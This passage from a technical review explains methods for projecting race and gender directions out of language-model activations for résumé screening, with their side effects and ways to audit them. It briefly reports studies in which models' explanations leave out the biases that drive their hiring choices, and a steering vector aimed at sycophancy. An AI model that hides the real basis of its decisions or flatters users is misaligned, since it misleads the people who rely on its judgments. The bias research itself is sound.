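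They then projected out either this weighted direction or the ordinary mean difference. The bias score, which is 0 for a model with no preference, changed as follows in four of the models:

| Model | Before | Mean difference | Weighted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

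The weighted direction was far better in the first two models and slightly worse in the last. The mean difference is the right direction for equalising average linear scores at one layer, but a model's final answer is not a linear score of that layer, so a direction chosen for its connection with the answers can do better. But it may also fit the particular question too closely, like Nguyen and Tan's subspace.

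Cyberey and colleagues tested for this by asking what a named person does at work, with first names as the only clue to gender. Before the edit, Qwen-1.8B's answers differed most between men's and women's names for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. The edit narrowed most of the largest gaps after the researchers adjusted for the new prompts' different average activation. However, the test measured stereotypes in generated text rather than decisions about applicants.

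Their experiments cover only gender, which they treat as a single line from masculine to feminine. They warn that a model can look fair on each attribute separately and still be biased against people with a particular combination of attributes.

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) added vectors to the activations of Mistral 7B instead of removing directions. They built a vector for each of eight attributes, including race, age, nationality and religion, from 300 pairs of more and less stereotypical answers to multiple-choice questions. One question describes a car with David Li and Timothy Schneider in it and asks who was driving. The unedited model chose David Li, and the steered model correctly answered that there was no way to tell.

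Accuracy improved by 12.8% on average on new questions of the same type, by 8.3% on a second test of bias, and by only 1% on a third. Because Siddique and colleagues push every activation by the same amount, they have to choose the direction and strength in advance. This is a serious drawback for hiring, because a push that corrects a bias against one group will worsen a bias in its favour. Moving everyone to the same position along the race direction does not require knowing which group the model is biased towards.

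### Newer models and closed models

That advantage matters because the direction of the bias has changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. Among OpenAI's models, the race gap was 2.1 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 and 0.6 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and it had disappeared by 2026.

Other recent audits still find gaps. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. On average, models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Models without this training showed much smaller effects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 gender biases, all favouring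 women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. None of these biases were mentioned in the models' explanations.

Instructions still do not reliably remove bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models that read Japanese résumés preferred women. The preference persisted when the prompt told them to ignore names and gender, but deleting the names removed almost all of it. A recruiter might prefer this simpler remedy if the résumés contained few other proxies for gender.

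These audits confirm that the problem exists in newer models, but they do not test whether removing a direction would solve it. Wang and colleagues come closest, because they also looked inside some open models. They measured how much each attribute contributed to the hiring decision at each layer of Olmo-3-32B, before and after instruction training. In the later layers, training shifted the contributions of being female and being Black towards hiring, and the contribution of being disabled slightly against it. A direction estimated before such training may therefore not have the same effect afterwards, and anyone who updates a model should estimate it again. Disability is also a candidate for affine editing, since the bias there works against the disadvantaged group.

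Independent researchers cannot compute or remove a race direction in a model without access to its activations. Karvonen and Marks measured gaps in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they could edit only the four open models. Outsiders can still swap names in a closed model's prompts, vary the context and compare the answers, but they cannot find out whether equal decisions conceal a difference like the one in Gemma-3 12B.

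Companies that run closed models can make such edits themselves, and the edit's success in four open models from two developers is a good reason to try. But its side effects differed considerably even between the two Gemma-3 models, so a recruiter cannot infer from the open models how well it would work in the closed model she uses. She would have to rely on the company's tests or choose an open model that she can edit and check herself.

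## What does the projection damage or make worse?

Projecting out a race direction also deletes anything else the model encodes along it. Suppose competence adds (2, 2) to an activation, race adds (0, 3), and random noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each number. The recruiter's competence vector is (2, 2), and projecting out race leaves (2, 0). If half the applicants of a given race are competent, the best cut-off on the original vector sorts 92% of their résumés correctly. The best cut-off on the projected vector sorts only 84% correctly, because the second number was also evidence of competence and the projected vector gives it no weight.

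The damage depends on how many directions an edit removes and which ones. In the BERT experiment on parts of speech, INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed only 17 and erased more of the linear information. BERT's ability to predict missing words fell most when LEACE was applied at layer 11, but INLP did the most harm at layer 6, so the two methods support different conclusions about how BERT works. When an edit removes hundreds of dimensions, nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from losing part-of-speech information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, warn that INLP also makes random changes to activations, and they recommend mean projection or LEACE for experiments of this kind.

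*LEACE* (Belrose et al.) separates the two kinds of loss more carefully, in experiments that edit every layer of larger language models. It measures how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits before editing. Removing part of speech raised this to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral removal, which is worse than the 2.90 bits needed when guessing each token from its overall frequency. Removing the same number of directions at random left the figure at 0.69. LEACE and spectral removal both erase all linear information about part of speech, so the difference between 1.73 and 3.24 is damage to other information.

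### How a probe can remove competence instead of race

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP can damage useful information even under ideal conditions. They assumed that some entries of the activation encode only the unwanted concept, that others encode only the task, and that the concept's own entries predict it perfectly. Even then, a probe for a concept such as race may also use the task entries.

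Take four résumés, where the first number stands for competence and the second for race:

| | Competent | Not competent |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Group B | (1, −3) | (−1, −1) |

The sign of the second number identifies the group with certainty. But many probes are trained to put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, or end up doing so after long training. A boundary that uses race alone is 1 unit from the nearest résumés, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A slanted boundary with the weights (1, 1) is 1.41 units from all four résumés, so this kind of training leads to it. The resulting probe gives competence as much weight as race, although half of each group is competent. This happens because the group A résumé nearest the race-only boundary is competent and the nearest group B résumé is not.

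Now let the recruiter start with the vector (1, 0), which measures competence and ignores race. Projecting out the probe gives

(1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

Group A now averages −1 and group B averages 1, so the edit has introduced a racial gap into a fair score. The competent member of group A and the incompetent member of group B both score 0. A second round of INLP removes the only remaining dimension, which leaves no information in the activations. Projecting out the mean difference, which is (0, 4) in this example, would have left her vector unchanged.

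Kumar and colleagues proved in general that the first projection mixes the task's information with the concept's, that later projections cannot undo the mixing, and that enough rounds of projection can reduce every activation to zero.

To test this on real models, they trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the unwanted concept, so the classifiers could not learn to rely on it and INLP should not have affected them. They then ran INLP on data in which the concept and the task were correlated, keeping the classifiers' weights fixed. When INLP removed information about negation words, the accuracy of a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero. Accuracy fell below 60% on two sets of tweets, one with gender removed and the other with the author's race removed.

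Stopping early did not reliably help. In a synthetic test, the classifier had to detect number words, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier already depended more on length by the time its accuracy began to drop. At that point, changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Shauli Ravfogel, one of INLP's developers, agreed in a comment on the LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* that such constructions exist, but said the methods are "effective in practice". The experiments on tweets make that hard to accept for a classifier with fixed weights and many rounds of INLP. They are much weaker evidence against newer methods. Kumar and colleagues expected any method based on probes to fail in similar ways, but LEACE and mean projection use group averages, which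 a few résumés near a boundary barely affect. A milder form of the problem remains, because if the groups' rates of competence differ, the difference between their means still partly reflects competence.

### The cost to a model's general knowledge

Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, to measure how much the edit damages a model that keeps running afterwards. They applied the same affine edit as in their hiring experiments.

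| Model | Points lost on MMLU | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.1 | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7 | 69.5% |

The loss is negligible in the first two models. In Gemma-3 12B it amounts to about one in twenty of the questions the model used to get right, which is a large loss from removing two directions per layer.

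The Gemma-3 models also stopped giving valid answers when Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender components to zero, although the same plain projection worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral. They suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations are the cause. For example, if the groups' averages along the race direction are 900 and 1,000, projection moves every applicant's activations by about 950 to remove a difference of 100, while the affine edit moves each group's average by only 50. Scaling each entry by its standard deviation before computing the direction also reduced the loss on MMLU.

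MMLU tests knowledge, so a small loss on it does not guarantee that a model still judges résumés well. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8%. This suggests that the edited models accept about as many candidates on average in those settings, but they could be accepting different ones.

### Protecting the task with SPLINCE

If the recruiter knows which information she needs, she can require the projection to preserve it. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) had called existing methods "overzealous" for removing desirable features along with unwanted ones. The method called SPLICE earlier, which Holstege and colleagues renamed SPLINCE in the published version, is a direct answer to this problem. Let d be the mean difference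 between the racial groups and t the mean difference between competent and incompetent résumés. SPLINCE looks for a matrix P with

Pd = 0 and Pt = t

The first condition gives linear guardedness, and the second leaves the covariance between the activations and the competence label unchanged. Of the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least.

Let d = (1, 2) and t = (2, 1), and let the recruiter use t itself as her competence vector.

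| | Vector | Gap between racial groups | Gap between competent and incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| Orthogonal projection | (1.2, −0.6) | 0 | 1.8 |
| SPLINCE | (3.33, −1.67) | 0 | 5 |

In the two-dimensional example, SPLINCE multiplies the orthogonal vector by 2.78. The noise in the scores grows by the same factor and the applicants keep the same order, so the lost information isn't recovered. The direction can't change because only one line in two dimensions is orthogonal to d. With hundreds of dimensions, SPLINCE can produce a vector in a different direction, and so a different ranking, but preserving the covariance doesn't guarantee preserving the accuracy. The closer d and t are to parallel, the more SPLINCE has to stretch what remains. In two dimensions, a cosine of 0.95 between them would require a factor of about 10.

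The choice of method matters most when the edited activations are passed to fixed weights, such as a language model's output layer. Holstege and colleagues found that SPLINCE did better than the older methods on the *Bias in Bios* biographies and on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can work out which of two workers a pronoun refers to. SPLINCE's value is less certain in a model's middle layers, because later layers may not use the preserved covariance in the intended way.

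As noted earlier, the choice between projections that remove the same directions stops mattering if the recruiter trains a new linear classifier after the edit, unless training penalises large weights. To see why, call two such projections P₁ and P₂. The part of an activation that P₂ removes, x − P₂x, is then something that P₁ maps to zero, so P₁x = P₁P₂x. Any linear score of P₁x is therefore also a linear score of P₂x with different weights:

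w · P₁x = (P₁ᵀw) · P₂x

The same set of scores is therefore available in training after either projection. With a penalty on large weights, the projections differ because the same scores may require larger weights after one than after the other. In the example, the weights (2, 1) produce SPLINCE's scores after its own projection. The smallest weights that produce those scores after the orthogonal projection are (3.33, −1.67), which are 1.67 times as long, so the penalty would discourage them.

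SPLINCE preserves the label's covariance whatever the label measures. If past managers' hiring decisions serve as the competence label, t is the difference between the people they hired and the people they rejected. It then includes the managers' preference for rowers and may include their dislike of Black applicants. The condition Pt = t keeps all of this. Both racial groups would have the same average score, but the scores would still separate the people the managers favoured from everyone else as strongly as before.

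### How removing one bias can increase another

Even if the recruiter successfully removes race, gender might matter more afterwards. Suppose that competence, race and gender contribute independently to her scores, with variances of 1, 4 and 1. Gender then accounts for a sixth of the variation in scores. Projecting out race raises that share to half, although it leaves the gender component unchanged. The gap between men and women can therefore grow when she invites only the top few applicants.

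Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, studied this effect in CLIP and similar models of images and text. These models compare an image with a query by the cosine between their vectors. Gerych and colleagues define a query's bias as its cosine with one group's direction minus its cosine with another's. For any bias orthogonal to the removed directions, they show that

bias after projection = bias before × (length of query before / length after)

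The ratio is above 1 whenever the projection removes anything. For a query that keeps 56% of its length, like the hair-colour vector described earlier, all orthogonal biases grow by a factor of about 1.8. This factor multiplies every image's score for that query equally, so by itself it does not change which images rank highest. The ranking changes because the removed component no longer contributes to the scores.

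If the directions for two protected attributes are not orthogonal, projecting out one can create a bias along the other. For example, if the race direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gender direction is (1, 0), the concept vector (0, 1) has no gender component. Projecting out race changes it to (−0.48, 0.36), which has a gender component of −0.48.

Gerych and colleagues propose WRING, a method that rotates the vector instead of projecting it. It replaces the vector's component in the space spanned by the groups' directions with one of equal length that has the same cosine with every group's direction. This preserves the vector's length and its cosine with any vector orthogonal to that space.

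They tested several methods on recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs. Each edit targeted only gender, and they measured how much accuracy differed between groups defined by gender and by three other attributes. The figures are in percentage points.

| Method | Gender gap | Age gap | Skin-tone gap | Nose-shape gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Projection | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
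| WRING | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| FairerCLIP, which needs labels and training | 11.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 13.5 |

Projection reduced the gender gap by about 5 points but more than tripled the age gap. WRING did better on gender, age and nose shape but increased the skin-tone gap more than projection did, so rotation does not fully solve the problem. The trained method had by far the worst side effects.

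The paper's other main experiments measure how much bias changes for an attribute that nobody tried to remove. The changes are much smaller with WRING than with projection. However, the experiments measure only the absolute size of the change, so a reduction in bias counts the same as an increase. The accuracy gaps are therefore better evidence that projection makes other biases worse. Those gaps come from image models, though, and might not be the same size in a ranking of résumés.

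### The case for keeping race in the model

All these objections are about the side effects of removing race, and take it as given that removing it is desirable. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) challenges that premise. It reports that some language models are more biased when they fail to represent race, and that strengthening the representation reduces their bias.

One study compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. It used explicit prompts to test whether the model agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". It also used implicit prompts, which didn't mention race, to test how the model paired "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver".

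| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype when asked explicitly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Paired "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Random pairing would give 50% in the second row. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of colours, the aligned model's figure was only 38.5%.

Sun and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3 8B to test how the models interpreted "black" and "white". They copied the activations for these words from the implicit prompts into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned version, the copied activations pushed the answer towards colour by almost the same amount as activations from prompts that were plainly about colour. The unaligned version leaned slightly towards race. Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model's safeguards against racism depend on recognising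 that race is involved, and that ambiguous words don't trigger them.

The aligned 8B model paired "black" with the negative word 97.3% of the time, and strengthening its representation of race lowered that rate. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the rate to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and did almost nothing after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced the rate to 42.4%.

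Fine-tuning only the early layers also lowered explicit bias, from 61.1% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning all the layers lowered it to 0.5%, but the share of responses without a clear answer rose from 0.7% to 16.8%. The fine-tuning examples taught the model to write about racial disparities as well as to recognise race, so replacing activations gives clearer evidence that recognition matters. That replacement had a substantial effect but left the model far from neutral.

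If later layers of a running model use the race direction to detect and suppress a stereotype, erasing that direction early could disable the correction while leaving the stereotype intact in other directions. This is more plausible because the projection leaves behind proxies for race and nonlinear information about it.

Defenders of erasure can fairly reply that Sun and colleagues never projected anything out. They compared models that differed in all of their alignment training, then added information about race. An aligned model that reads "black" as a colour may also pair it with negative words because of phrases like "black mood", in which case erasing race would neither cause nor remove the association. Sun and colleagues count any pairing that someone could plausibly read as racial, which is a reasonable standard for identifying offensive output but does little to explain why the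 model produced it.

Hiring decisions also differ from word association. Karvonen and Marks edited race at every layer, and the racial gaps in interview rates almost disappeared. They aimed to neutralise the effect of race on decisions, not to delete every association the model has with it. Their result is direct evidence about hiring, unlike the word pairings. A useful next experiment would apply their edit separately to the early and late layers, and measure interview gaps and implicit associations each time. If early layers detect race and late layers use it to decide, the late edit might reduce the gaps without stopping the model from detecting race.

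The warning does not apply to the recruiter's own competence scores. Each score is a dot product, with no later layers in which a safeguard could act, so a race component in the vector can only shift the score.

Many other tasks need the attribute. A model must represent gender to work out who "she" refers to in a sentence about Maria and John, and a model giving medical advice needs a patient's sex to list the likely causes of abdominal pain. A moderation system that cannot represent race will have trouble recognising racial slurs. Bolukbasi and colleagues left words like "queen" unedited because gender is part of their meaning.

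Projecting out race may also weaken a model's representation of relevant experience. For example, membership of the National Society of Black Engineers on a résumé is a clue to an applicant's race and also evidence of engineering experience. A recruiter can limit the damage by applying the projection only when the model decides whom to interview. She can use the unedited model to summarise applications or to check her job advertisement for discriminatory wording, which it could hardly do without representing race.

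## How can one tell whether a projection has worked?

After projecting race out of her competence vector, the recruiter could check the result by training a probe to predict race from the edited activations, or by seeing whether a bias score has fallen. Either check can suggest that the projection worked when it failed.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

A probe may fail because the activations contain no information about race. It may also fail because it is linear, because the recruiter tested it on the résumés she used to fit LEACE, or because it had too little data. The result also depends on how many of the test texts reveal race.

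In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured this effect with linear probes for gender, race, religion and age in six open models. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. On counterfactual pairs, where every sentence contains a marker such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was 1.000 for every model and attribute. When only 30% of 300 sentences had a marker, it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

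The drop follows from simple probability. Suppose the markers are unmistakable and a share α of texts have one. If we draw one text from each group, the probe ranks them correctly when at least one has a marker and guesses when neither does:

best AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

For α = 0.3 the limit is 0.755, slightly above the measured values. Hai and Li prove that under their assumptions no probe, linear or nonlinear, can exceed it.

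An audit can reliably detect race only if the best AUC exceeds 0.5 by clearly more than chance variation:

best AUC − 0.5 ≥ (z₁ + z₂) / √(3n)

Here n is the number of test texts, split equally between two groups. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.64, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real signal, z₂ is 0.84. Solving for n gives

n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 × (best AUC − 0.5)²)

If 5% of the résumés contain a clear marker of race, the best possible AUC is 0.549, and the recruiter needs about 870 résumés. If only 20% of the résumés come from Black applicants, she needs about 1,360, because unequal groups make the AUC estimate noisier. With 1,000 résumés in that case, even an ideal probe would miss the signal about three times in ten. When a probe fails on a sample smaller than the required size, Hai and Li recommend reporting the result as "underpowered", not as evidence that the model is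 unbiased.

After a projection, the signal that remains is probably weaker, so she needs more data. If the marked texts of the two groups lie only a small number s of standard deviations apart, the smallest detectable share of marked texts is about

α* ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

With s = 0.5 and 5% of texts marked, this requires about 42,000 résumés, even with equal groups.

Nonlinear probes usually need more data than linear ones. On Hai and Li's samples of 300 unedited sentences, linear probes detected the attribute in 69 of 72 tests, small neural networks in 53 and kernel classifiers in 46.

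These calculations count only explicit markers, but texts without them also contain clues, so real résumés may be easier to classify than the calculations suggest. Hai and Li applied their gender probes to sentences about occupations that did not mention gender. The probes separated mostly male from mostly female occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87.

### Why a lower bias score is weak evidence

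A bias score can fall because the model answers fewer questions. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show this for BBQ, a widely used test with questions about two people and an "unknown" option. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't reveal the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The score for these questions is

share of questions answered with a person × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

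If a model names a person in 90% of the questions and follows the stereotype in 70% of those answers, its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If an edit makes it name a person only 30% of the time, the score falls to 0.12, although its preference for the stereotype has not changed.

BBQ also has questions where the text gives the answer. The bias score for these questions leaves out "unknown" responses, so it does not count them as errors. Li and colleagues computed the mean difference in activations between stereotypical and non-stereotypical answers, then removed the activations' components along that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bias score for ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories, but the score for questions with a definite answer fell in only 8 and rose for age and religion. In a sample of 1,500 questions with a definite answer, 20.8% of the responses wrongly switched to "unknown". For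 religion, 83.2% did.

These figures come from an extreme edit that subtracted eight times each activation's component along the direction, whereas ordinary projection subtracts it once. Across 99 settings, the change in answer rate explained a median of 4% of the change in how often the model chose the stereotype, though it explained more than half in 17% of the settings. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same method reduced the preference for stereotypes with little change in the answer rate. A developer therefore has to measure the answer rate for each model and edit. In hiring, this means counting how often a chat model declines to decide, as well as how often it says yes.

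### Random-direction controls

Editing a model's representations along any direction might change its answers, whether or not that direction represents race. A random-direction control repeats the edit with random directions of the same length to check whether the original direction has a larger effect.

Li and colleagues used 20 random directions as a control for their age direction. The age direction lowered the rate of stereotypical answers by 3 percentage points, while the random ones changed it by about 0.2 points on average. The p-value was 0.048, about the lowest possible with 20 controls. For religion, the p-value was 0.20, so the fitted direction's effect could be due to chance. Li and colleagues note that without the control they would have reported an effect that was not there.

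Outperforming random directions is weak evidence that a projection has worked, however. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost orthogonal to any given vector, so projecting it out of a competence vector changes almost nothing. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used stricter controls in Qwen3-14B, comparing them with a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so the paper adjusted each vector's strength until all of them had the same effect on the model's next-token probabilities for unrelated text.

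| Control | How Luo and colleagues made it | Controls that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction in the activation space | 0 of 320 |
| Main directions | Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 0 of 320 |
| Flipped pairs | The same examples, with the two sides of each pair swapped at random before averaging | 4 of 320 |

Because of the four successes, the real vector narrowly missed the strict significance threshold for the third control. But all four of those control vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with cosines above 0.8. Random swapping often leaves much of the original direction in place, and a quarter of the flipped vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how similar the controls are to the real vector. Reporting this matters even more for projection, because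 projecting out a vector has the same effect as projecting out its opposite.

The same-race name pairs that Tripathy and Buckmann used are another kind of control.

### White-box sensitivity auditing

The name swaps described so far are black-box tests, which change the input and compare the outputs. A white-box audit changes the activations instead. In the method of Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, an auditor:

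1. removes explicit mentions of race or gender from the test cases;
2. estimates a direction for the attribute from separate texts;
3. moves each activation to a neutral position along that direction;
4. pushes it by λ times the direction, for values of λ from −1 to 1, and records the decision each time;
5. fits a straight line to the results, whose slope is the model's sensitivity to the attribute.

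Changing the stated gender on credit applications altered Llama-3.1-8B's average rating of applicants as bad risks by less than 1 percentage point. The white-box audit gave a slope of about 5 points, with worse ratings towards the masculine end.

The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the audit's range of λ covers the strongest gender signals in its reference texts and most applications contain weaker ones. But a test with first names supports the audit. When Cyberey and colleagues used only names that belong almost entirely to one sex, the black-box gap for Llama rose to 4.3 points, compared with as low as 0.5 for a wider range of names.

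The results on race are harder to interpret. Cyberey and colleagues asked models to convict or acquit defendants based on a short statement. They built one race direction from texts in different dialects and another from texts in which people wrote as themselves and as someone of another race. The table shows the effects on conviction rates in percentage points, where positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

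| Model | Dialect changed in the text | Race stated in the text | Dialect direction | Identity direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B, a legal model | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two white-box measurements always agree on the direction of the bias, but for Saul-7B one is four times the other, perhaps because the two vectors came from different layers. In all four models, stating that a defendant was Black made a conviction less likely, the opposite of what both audits found. The audits may have found a real bias linked to dialect, but the directions they used evidently do not capture everything the models associate with race. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a concept lies along a single line,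 which is not true of every concept.

An audit that tests only a model's later layers can also miss the influence of a protected attribute. Tripathy and Buckmann found that pushing Gemma-3 12B's later layers along the race difference had little effect, but inserting those layers' difference vectors at layer 24 flipped the model's decisions.

If the recruiter audits her own scores, she needs a different race direction from the one she projected out, because moving activations along the removed direction cannot change her edited scores, even if racial bias remains.

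### Vectors depend on who wrote the examples

People often ask a language model to write the contrasting texts for a concept vector, and the choice of model can change the vector considerably. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical prompts for six concepts, including confidence and creativity, and computed the vectors in a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training.

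The two versions of each vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.67. Vectors from two halves of the same model's texts had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so small samples do not explain the difference. For "repetition" the cosine similarity was −0.25, so the two versions pointed in partly opposite directions.

The experiment did not include race or competence, but the same problem could easily affect them. If two versions of a race direction have a cosine of 0.67 with each other, a competence vector orthogonal to one can still have a cosine of up to 0.74 with the other. Eldagla and colleagues advise reporting which model wrote the texts or averaging over several models. The recruiter could also rebuild both vectors with texts from a second model and check whether her applicants' ranking changes much.

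### A test procedure for the recruiter

The recruiter should first set aside résumés that she did not use to build either vector, and decide how large a gap she would accept. Suppose she has 1,000 such résumés, 200 of them from Black applicants. She can then run these tests in order:

1. **Group averages.** She compares the two groups' average scores on the new résumés. This can rule out a large gap in averages, but with 1,000 résumés the margin of error is about 0.16 standard deviations. If the test fails, she should estimate the race direction again before going on.

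2. **Nonlinear probes.** She trains several kinds of classifier to predict race from the edited activations. If one succeeds on new résumés, race is still recoverable. If all fail, she can rule out only signals strong enough for them to detect. To find out how strong that is, she can plant a weak artificial signal and see whether they find it, much as Eldagla and colleagues did to check their own negative result. This test matters most if she releases the activations or lets the model keep running.

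3. **Invitation rates at the real cut-off.** She compares the share of each group that passes her cut-off. If she invites about 20% of applicants, the margin of error for the gap is about 6 percentage points. The four-fifths rule would allow a gap of only 4 points, so she would need about 2,400 résumés to rule out a violation.

4. **Error rates by group.** She compares how often qualified applicants miss out on an interview in each group, and how often unqualified applicants get one. This can rule out large differences in treatment between equally qualified people, but only if the labels for who is qualified are themselves fair.

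5. **Proxies.** She changes the name, college, neighbourhood and dialect on each résumé, first separately and then together. She should look at individual changes in score as well as the average. This can rule out large effects of the proxies she changed, but not of others. If a chat model makes the decisions, she should also run a white-box audit.

6. **Random-direction controls.** She repeats the projection with random directions and with directions computed after shuffling the race labels. If the real direction shrinks the gaps far more than these do, she can rule out that removing just any direction would have worked as well. With 99 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

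7. **Task accuracy.** She checks how well the scores separate qualified from unqualified applicants of each race, before and after the projection. This can rule out a serious loss of useful information. Scores drawn at random would give both groups similar averages, invitation rates and error rates, but they would fail this test.
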